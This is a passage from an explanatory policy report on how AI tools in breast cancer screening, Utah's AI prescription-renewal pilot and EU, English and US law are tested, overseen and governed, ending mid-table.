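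These figures are harder to interpret because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Suppose the AI had no effect, and radiologists used it for 100,000 of 200,000 women, 1,240 of whom had detectable cancer. An even split would put 620 cancers in each group, or 6.2 per 1,000 women. But if radiologists were a little more likely to use the AI when an image worried them, and did so for 54 per cent of the women with cancer, the AI group would have 670 cancers and the other group 570. These are the rates PRAIM found, 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000.

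The comparison would instead understate AI's benefit if radiologists used it mostly to get through easy images quickly. Researchers can adjust for differences such as age, and if the software has scored every image in the background, they can compare women with similar scores. But they can't fully adjust for what a radiologist noticed before deciding whether to use AI. MASAI avoided this problem because a computer chose which women's images would be read with AI.

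PRAIM's results still support MASAI's, since in a different country's programme detection also rose without more recalls. But MASAI gives the better estimate of how much the AI contributed.

### What readers knew, and automation bias

MASAI's radiologists could see each woman's score before they read her images. They were instructed to look at the images first without the AI's marks and then with them, and to recall every woman with the special high-risk flag, except for obvious false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. It is unclear what other training the radiologists had before the first live case, or whether anyone gave them the software's error rates.

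The radiologists did not learn the results of the safety analysis until enrolment had ended, except for Kristina Lång, who led the trial and also read images. This kept a good early result from increasing their trust in the AI partway through. They did learn whether the women they recalled had cancer, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have increased their trust.

The team wanted the score to influence radiologists, which Lång and colleagues call taking advantage of the bias that AI introduces. A radiologist should raise fewer false alarms when they know that a group of women has very few cancers, and look harder when they know that a group has many. This approach risks automation bias.

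Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias, since false alarms did not increase. The radiologists did not follow every flag. In the safety analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women with the special flag, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

That is good evidence that readers could reject a wrong alarm, but we can infer little from it about whether they noticed when a score was wrongly low. Radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. These women may have had almost no cancers to find, or readers may have relaxed because they expected none. The later interval cancer results are reassuring for the AI group as a whole, but a count of interval cancers at each score would directly test whether readers missed cancers in women with low scores.

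A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of a wrong AI score on radiologists by giving them the same mammograms with correct scores, deliberately wrong scores or no scores. Telling half of them the software's error rates beforehand would also show whether that knowledge helps. The MASAI trial varied neither the accuracy of the scores nor what radiologists knew about them.

In ScreenTrustCAD, by contrast, the radiologists could not see the AI's results while they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. As in a silent trial, the software could not influence their first judgement. But it could still send a woman's images to the consensus meeting, so she could benefit from it. The disadvantage is that the radiologists get no help from the AI during the first reading, when they might overlook something.

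### The EDITH trial in the UK

The UK has begun a larger trial, called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). In February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would start that April with five AI systems. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, and the trial now has four systems. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that Cambridge is the first of 30 sites and that recruitment will take three years.

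The planned number of participants is 660,000. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes three groups:

- Two people read each woman's images, as now.
- One person reads the images and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI scores the images first, and the score determines whether one person or two will read them, much as in MASAI.

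Each screening centre will use all three methods, and the trial will assign them by clinic day. Each centre will also get one AI system at random. Towards the end, the researchers will run the systems on mammograms from the trial to compare their accuracy. People will make all final recall decisions.

The researchers will look for an increase of at least one cancer detected per 1,000 women, and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. In a programme with about 2.1 million screenings a year, that would mean about 2,100 more cancers detected and up to 4,200 more recalls.

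EDITH has a clearer introductory stage for readers than the MASAI reports describe. For a short time after a centre joins, two people will read the images as usual but may also consider the AI's result. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that this period lets the centre check its set-up and readers get used to AI results. Readers will therefore practise on real women's images, with the normal second reader still in place. The trial will also study reader behaviour, including the effects of experience, time on task and the AI's threshold.

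Some of what EDITH measures is specific to the UK. British women are screened every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next appointment. The first analysis will come before the interval cancers have been counted. Recruitment takes three years and follow-up at least three, so the full results on interval cancers are unlikely before late 2032.

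### Software updates after a trial

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara on images from one make of mammography machine. By the time the interval cancer results came out, that version had been in the trial for nearly five years. A screening programme that buys the product now may get a newer version that no trial has tested, and the same will probably be true of EDITH's systems in 2032.

Lång and colleagues stored the trial's mammograms with the women's outcomes so that new versions of the AI could be tested on them. Anyone with access can run a new version on the same images and check whether it gives high scores to the women who had cancer, including those with interval cancers. This takes far less time than another trial. A reasonable condition for release would be that the new version gives high scores to at least as many of these women as the previous version did, without giving more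 high scores overall.

The stored-image test would not show how radiologists respond to the new version. If its marks look different, or appear on twice as many images, radiologists may start to ignore them. A small change in the scores probably needs only the stored-image test and close monitoring, but a change in what radiologists see or in who gets a second reader needs at least a limited live trial.

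Thresholds also need a local check. ScreenPoint had set the software to give about a tenth of women the top score, but in MASAI only 7.2 per cent got it. If a tenth had, the Malmö radiologists would have had to do about 1,500 more second readings.

Outsiders can do these tests only if they have the images. The MASAI team has published its protocol and analysis plan and will share aggregated data under an agreement, but not individual records. EDITH allows wider access. Other researchers may request the mammograms after the trial, and the trial's committee will not refuse any reasonable request, according to the ISRCTN entry.

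### How long to wait

The case for moving quickly rests on the shortage of radiologists. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's* quotes Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, as saying that more than a fifth of the UK's breast radiology workforce is due to retire by 2030. NDTV reports that the number of imaging examinations is growing by about 8 per cent a year. Harden did not think the trial would be a quick fix. A programme that waits may no longer be able to provide two readers for every woman, and unaided single reading would be worse than the method MASAI tested.

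Before they had any interval cancer results, Lång and colleagues wrote in their safety report that programmes could consider using AI to ease staff shortages. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in 2023 wanted others to repeat the experiment many times before drawing general conclusions. The MASAI trial took place at one reading centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and a low recall rate. The team didn't record women's ethnicity, so nobody can check whether the software worked equally well across ethnic groups.

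Breast cancer screening has adopted software too early before, with an older generation of programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. A US study by Fenton and colleagues found that this software raised detection of in situ cancers by 34 per cent but did not increase detection of invasive ones. The software also increased false alarms and costs. Lång and colleagues conclude that its use could not be justified.

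Some programmes have already gone ahead with the new software:

- In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women with AI, and reading workload fell by a third, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.
- German centres used AI in routine screening as part of PRAIM.
- In Córdoba, Spain, radiologists had AI support for double reading from March 2021, as Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, describe.

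The Danish result did not come from a randomised trial, so other changes in screening may have contributed to it. The Córdoba approach was less risky because both radiologists remained and a mistake by the AI did not remove anyone from the process.

For a programme like Sweden's, MASAI is now enough to justify AI triage, provided that the programme checks its own thresholds and keeps counting interval cancers. The UK has better reason to run another trial, because of its three-year screening interval and its choice of four systems. Two-thirds of the women in EDITH will have AI-assisted reading, so the NHS will get some of the benefit before the trial ends. Programmes should be slower to cut radiologist posts than to adopt the software, because they can switch off a faulty version in a day but would need years to train radiologists to replace it.

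## Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In a pilot that Utah announced on 6 January 2026, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part legally in decisions about renewals. Doctors are due to check every decision for the first 1,250 patients, but only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals after that. In the breast screening trials, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every woman's images.

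### What the system decides

The AI decides whether a patient can have another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The full terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the company and the state signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. A renewal goes as follows:

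1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the label and checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It either sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

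The system refers a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the clinical guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

The contract's drug list has 192 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. The pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Becker's also reports that it excludes pain management drugs, but the list contains ibuprofen, celecoxib and other painkillers, so this probably refers to opioids.

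### A regulatory sandbox

Utah law normally reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. In 2024, the state set up a regulatory sandbox and created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run it. In a regulatory sandbox, a state suspends particular rules for one company for a limited time and collects data on what happens. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant relief only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

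The division agreed not to act against the company for letting an AI authorise renewals without a licence. It relaxed parts of the telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It also agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

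Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, although federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

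A sandbox lets a state gather evidence before it changes the law for everyone. The weakness of Utah's version is that the office must both foster innovation and protect the public, and it judges the results of the relief it grants.

### Three phases without pass marks

The contract divides the pilot by number of patients:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
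| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

News reports and the contract describe the first phase differently. Becker's, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, while HLTH (2026) reported the first 250 refills. The contract specifies the first 250 patients, with all drugs counted together. Its drug list has nine classes, so Becker's version would have required 2,250 reviews.

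The contract lists what the company must measure but sets no minimum result for moving to the next phase and doesn't name anyone to make that decision. Read literally, it would let phase two begin with the 251st patient. State officials later described a stricter rule in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They wrote that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, but gave no figure for it. The AI office can change or cancel the pilot, so its director, Zach Boyd, presumably makes the final decision, in consultation with the licensing division.

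Without a numerical threshold, any result is hard to interpret. If doctors agree with the AI 91 per cent of the time, one official could reasonably call that a pass and another a failure. The Swedish breast screening trial had a lenient condition for continuing, but everyone knew it before the results came in.

### How much 250 reviews can show

Suppose doctors review n renewals and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

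(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For 250 clean cases the upper bound is 1.2 per cent, and for 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent.

Phase one provides a little less assurance than that, because the AI refers many patients to a doctor. If it approves renewals for 180 of the 250 patients and none is a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors among its approvals is about 1.7 per cent. Some patients renew several drugs, which adds cases, but one patient's renewals are not independent of each other. If the AI makes a mistake about a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong.

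The bound is much weaker for any one class of drug. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and a mistake with one of these can cause a stroke or a serious bleed. If six of the first 250 patients took one of these drugs and the AI handled all six correctly, its true error rate for the class could still be as high as 39 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.) Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would have brought the bound down to 1.2 per cent for these drugs too.

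Rare serious harms could easily go undetected in the first two phases. Suppose one renewal in 2,000 leads to a serious injury, and each patient has one renewal. The chance of seeing no injury is 88 per cent among 250 patients and 54 per cent among all 1,250. If the company then processed 100,000 renewals a year, about 50 people would be injured each year. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 cases without an injury.

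Sampling in phase three would find such errors slowly. At 10,000 renewals a month, the same rate would produce five serious errors a month, and a 5 per cent sample would miss all five in about 77 per cent of months. Over a year, the sample would probably catch at least one error, but about 60 would have occurred by then. Doctors could find them sooner by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sampling the rest.

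Reviewers also usually assess the decision before any harm has appeared. A patient may take the drug for two months before a problem develops. The contract requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell the company. With patients' consent, the state could compare their hospital admissions with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor.

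### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase one, so it had probably handled fewer than 250 patients, unless the state had extended the phase. This table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 requests, to make them easier to compare:

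| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | 22 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Doctor considered the referral too cautious | 87 |

Reports of the pilot give doctors' agreement with the AI's renewals as either 91 or 97 per cent. The first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the other 9 per cent of cases, the first doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. The 97 per cent figure is the share of renewals that either doctor accepted.

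The 91 per cent figure is the better measure of agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctor accepted, and questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have accepted only about 83 per cent of the total.

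In slides prepared for a board, the State of Utah said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a sensible standard, because doctors often differ on how much information they want. A proper test would require two doctors to judge the same random sample of cases without seeing each other's answers.

The small sample also leaves the agreement rate uncertain. With 200 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 144 renewals, and an observed rate of 91 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 85 to 95 per cent.

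Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each renewal based on the information that the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. The contract doesn't require them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so automation bias could affect their decisions. It requires the company to train its doctors in the programme but sets no deadline. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, but the contract doesn't require the company to tell them the AI's error rate.

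The state has started an independent review, but its results do not appear to be public. An outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. About three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every disputed case as no higher than moderate.

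Doctors considered 31 per cent of the referrals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state welcomed the caution and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. Waiting is sensible because a more permissive system would approve cases that doctors had previously checked, and the earlier agreement rate might not apply to them. The contract has no rule for restarting the count of 250 patients after such a change.

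The evidence from before the pilot was also limited. In a study written by its own staff, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, although the top diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study is a poor guide to whether the AI can detect when a drug that someone has taken for years is no longer suitable.

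### The medical board's complaint

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to complain that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that assessment, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. Its chair, Alan Smith, later told the Associated Press (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

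The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They invited board members to review the data as it arrived and comment on future proposals.

The state was right that phase one didn't need to stop, since a doctor still had to approve each prescription. But the board's complaint that it wasn't consulted was justified. The contract provided for sharing the performance results with the state medical board, so the board was expected to have a role, yet nobody told it about the pilot before the pilot began.

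The board could also have improved the plan. After its members and those of the pharmacy board criticised the drug list in public, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed extra checks for several others:

- Patients on three drugs that prevent clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. They would start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor at about day 90.
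- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill.

The state's slides confirm that it removed one drug, clarified the process for others and updated the liability terms. Boyd has since set up a joint working group with the board.

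The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raised a concern about the later phases, when human review becomes occasional. The state's main answer to the medical board was that a doctor sees every renewal first, but this will no longer be true once phase two begins.

### Missed medication and wrong renewals

The case for the pilot rests on the harm done when people stop taking their drugs. The AI office's memorandum cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable costs. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford it. On these figures, that difficulty would account for around 375 deaths a year in Utah, which has about 1 per cent of the US population. Only some of these deaths would be due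 to expired prescriptions, and the AI could prevent only some of those.

Whether renewal or delay is riskier depends on the drug. If a man has taken a statin safely for years, renewing it without a visit carries little risk, and a long lapse could contribute to a heart attack. But lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can harm a fetus. If a woman has become pregnant since her last appointment and doesn't mention it, renewing her prescription could be worse than a short delay. With drugs that prevent clots, wrongly renewing or wrongly delaying a prescription can seriously harm the patient.

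Pharmacy records aren't enough to decide most of these cases because they show what a patient collected, but not recent blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's note to stop the drug. The AI office acknowledged that the missing information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot covers. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment, but rejected this because about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it proposed that the company recommend these options and record why a patient declines.

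The office argued in part that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the same memorandum mentions kidney tests for people on metformin and liver tests for people on statins, and both drugs are on the list. The office's comparison with current practice is a stronger argument. Busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, without contacting the prescriber.

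That emergency refill suggests a compromise for patients whose records are missing. The AI could approve 30 days of a lower-risk drug and require an appointment before the next renewal. A patient with no regular doctor would still get the drug in time to prevent a lapse, and a mistake would last one month instead of three.

### The pilot in late 2026

About seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in phase one, with doctors approving every renewal, according to the latest report on its progress. The contract was due to expire on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted its single extension of up to a year, and it is unclear whether the state did. If Doctronic had seen fewer than 250 patients in those seven months, phase two's 1,000 patients would take more than two years at the same pace, but the contract can't run beyond October 2027.

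The state has nevertheless expanded its sandbox, announcing three more clinical pilots on 5 October 2026. One is a second renewal system, from the company August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that this system will serve only stable adults and screen them for suicidal thoughts, and that licensed prescribers will at first review each refill before the patient receives it. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the wider programme will have outside evaluators, and that two large health systems have agreed to test AI tools and report their findings to the state.

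## Legal duties to test, inform and train

Utah suspended some of its rules so that a company could try out an automated system, whereas the European Union has added rules. Its AI Act of 2024 will require companies to test high-risk systems before selling them and to tell buyers how accurate they are. Buyers will have to put trained people in charge of the systems. The EU has postponed most of these duties, so nobody can yet say how well they work. Narrower rules in England and the United States took effect sooner.

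### Which EU duties have begun

The AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first includes systems for specific listed uses, such as face searches and some assessments of whether a person will reoffend. The second includes AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. Software that warns of sepsis or reads mammograms would usually belong to the second group.

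The duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). With the changes in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the timetable is now:

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
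| Follow the rules for tests in real-world conditions (Article 60) | 2 August 2026 |
| Test, inform, allow human oversight and assign trained staff (Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26), for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Bring public authorities' older systems into line | 2 August 2030 |

A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the Act's high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The 2030 deadline applies to public authorities but not to private hospitals. In 2032, a private hospital could buy an unchanged sepsis model first sold in July 2028, and neither the seller nor the hospital would owe those duties, though medical device law would still apply. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning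 a system that needs it.

### From the company to the police officer

If a company wants to sell a Belgian police force a face-search program like the one in the UK's Police National Database, the 2024 wording of Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will apply, because the Omnibus did not amend them.

Under Article 9, the company must test the program before selling it, using measures and thresholds that it defined beforehand. The Queensland laboratory lacked this kind of check, although Article 9 lets the company choose the thresholds. For most of the listed uses, the company also judges its own compliance. For a face-search program, it can do so only if it has fully followed the EU's technical standards. Otherwise an outside body must check the program, and for police systems that body is the national authority.

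Article 13 requires instructions that state the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could reduce it, such as blurred images. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the results for particular groups. For the Cognitec algorithm, that could have meant telling buyers how much more often it returned wrong faces for Black women than for white women. If the instructions specify a threshold of 0.90, a force that lowers it to 0.80 breaks its duty under Article 26 to follow them. If they leave the choice to the buyer, the force could lower the threshold, as British police chiefs did in 2024.

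In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "validation data" means data that developers use to evaluate and tune a model, and "testing data" means data for the final independent check. A police force that asks a vendor for validation data could therefore receive tuning images instead of error rates.

The instructions go to the police force, but Article 13 does not require the force to pass them on to its officers. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring the company to design the program so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard a result and stop the program. Before the force acts on a face match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, unless that requirement is disproportionate for the police under EU or national law.

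Article 26 requires the force to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so they must be trained before their first live search. But the article doesn't specify what the training must contain, and a force might try to meet the requirement with a course that covers only how to operate the program. If the force has reason to think that using the program as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the company and the national authority. The authority can also order the program off the market.

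The most serious omission is a duty to validate locally. The force must monitor the program and make sure that any input data it controls is suitable, but it does not have to test the program on its own images before the first live search. A laboratory that follows ISO/IEC 17025 must at least show that it can achieve a method's required performance itself. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different hospitals, which suggests that buyers of AI need a similar rule.

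The duty to share information is stronger between companies. If a start-up turns another company's AI into a high-risk system, the start-up becomes responsible for that system. Under the amended Article 25, the original company must tell the start-up about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing, unless the original company has clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

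Outsiders get less information. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain a system's documents through the authority that supervises the AI market. But they have to know what to ask for, because companies need not send them test results unprompted. Such a body could learn of a bias as late as the UK's data protection regulator did. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it, which is far less than the code and test records that Corey Pickett won access to in New Jersey.

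### Tests in real conditions

Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real cases before the system goes on sale. The Omnibus extended this permission from the listed uses to many regulated products, including medical devices, without replacing the existing rules for those products.

The company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, though no reply within 30 days can count as approval. The company must also ensure that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Participants must normally give informed consent. Police can test without it if asking for consent would make the test impossible, as with an unknown man on CCTV, but the test must not harm the person and the company must delete their data afterwards.

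A live test under Article 60 can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. That would be enough for a silent trial in a large hospital. A small hospital might need longer to collect enough sepsis cases, so it would have to run the trial jointly with other hospitals or rely on other rules for medical studies. Article 60 allows live testing but does not require it, so a company that has done enough testing on stored images can skip the live stage.

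The Omnibus also adds Article 4a, which lets companies and users process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find or correct bias. This gives a European hospital a clearer legal basis for comparing a high-risk system's results between ethnic groups, but does not oblige it to do so.

### A weaker duty to teach staff about AI

The original Article 4 required companies and users to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new version, they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

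According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official version of the Omnibus, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms. This objection is reasonable, because the same article covers both a hospital's sepsis software and a florist's chatbot. The change will matter little for high-risk systems once Article 26 takes effect, because that article sets a stricter standard. Until then, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's only general duty to train the people who use these systems.

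### The forensic code for England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator's code in England applies to a list of activities, including DNA analysis, fingerprint comparison and crime scene examination, whatever technology a laboratory uses. It would therefore cover a DNA extraction robot like the one in Queensland, which the AI Act would not have covered because the robot is not AI. The code does not cover hospital software or prison risk scores, and it covers a police face search only if the search is part of a listed activity.

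For a new method, the code requires the laboratory to establish what users of its results need, assess the risks, set acceptance criteria, test the method and write a report. The laboratory also writes a short statement of the outcome for those who will decide how to use the results. This comes closer than the AI Act to giving sign-off staff the test results. A summary can still mislead them, as the abstract of the Project 13 report did, so they need access to the full report too. Under the code, people should also show their competence before they do casework alone.

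The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of compliance and non-compliance with the code of practice* defines a practitioner as anyone directly involved in a forensic activity, including police officers, and says that experts must disclose a lack of accreditation. *Regulator's notification 03/2025* (2025) explains that practitioners must declare whether they complied with the code. If they did not, they must describe what they did to reduce the risk, which helps the court decide whether to admit the evidence.

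A declaration of compliance doesn't give the method's error rates, so defence lawyers would still have to ask for the test results. But if a laboratory's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial, the regulator can stop the laboratory from doing that work until it has fixed the problem, and nobody used such a power in Queensland.

The public has no comparable view of the AI that police use. The British government has planned a registry under Police.AI, a national centre for AI in policing, but it is unclear whether the registry has opened or what forces will have to disclose in it. For face searches, a useful entry would give the threshold and each group's error rates at that threshold. The police have so far refused to disclose their threshold, so they might well leave it out if entries are voluntary.

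### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. Like a similar memorandum from the Biden administration, it set minimum practices that agencies must follow before using AI. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both documents to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The idea of minimum practices survived a change of president, unlike much other AI policy.

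The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* lists diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the presumed high-impact uses in health care. A sepsis alert in a federal veterans' hospital would therefore qualify, but the memorandum would not cover the same alert in a private hospital. If the prison tool PATTERN counts as AI, it should also qualify, because a risk category can affect when a prisoner leaves prison.

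Agencies had a year to put seven practices in place for high-impact AI:

- They test the system before use, in a way that reflects the conditions it will face.
- They assess its likely impact beforehand.
- They monitor it once it is in use.
- They train and assess the people who operate it, and those who use its output.
- They provide human oversight and accountability.
- They give people harmed by a decision a way to appeal.
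- They consult users and the public.

The fourth practice, as Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* describes it, covers more than operator training. It would include a prison official who never operates PATTERN but relies on the category it produces. An agency must also arrange an independent review before an official accepts the risks of a high-impact system, so at least one person outside the project should see the evidence. Agencies that do not follow the minimum practices must stop using the system, as aiforlawyers also reports in *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation*.

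The memorandum leaves agencies several ways around these rules. They can exempt small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The same officer must both promote AI within the agency and oversee compliance, a conflict much like the one in Utah's AI office. Public reporting provides some check. Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year and a compliance plan every two years, but the list needn't include error rates.

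### What US clinicians can see

A separate federal rule, which the US health department completed in December 2023, requires certified electronic health record systems to let users such as doctors and nurses see how certain predictive tools work. The information, often called a model card, includes a tool's purpose, the data behind it, uses to avoid, tests of validity and fairness, and plans for updates. The requirement took effect in January 2025.

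Of these laws, this rule most directly addresses the problem of sign-off staff who never see the test results. A nurse could in principle open the card for the sepsis model that had just sent her an alert. However, the supplier may state that it has no results from outside testing, and nothing obliges the hospital to train her or check that she has read the card. The rule applies to the health record supplier, so a hospital that uses a separate program may have to gather the information itself.

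In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. It is unclear whether the department has adopted the proposal. Clinicians may rarely read the cards, but that is a poor reason to abolish them, because a hospital's safety team can read them for the staff and use them to plan a silent trial. Without the requirements, the team would have to depend on what each supplier agreed to disclose.

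The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It advises hospitals to ask suppliers for evidence of testing, check for bias, monitor tools in use, train staff for their roles and report safety problems confidentially. Because accreditation helps hospitals qualify for public insurance payments, the guidance could have more effect than many laws if it became an accreditation standard.

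### Who receives the results and who can halt use

| Rules | Who must receive test results | When staff need training | Who can halt use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from 2027–28 | The buyer, through the instructions | Before overseeing the system | The overseer, the buyer or the national authority |
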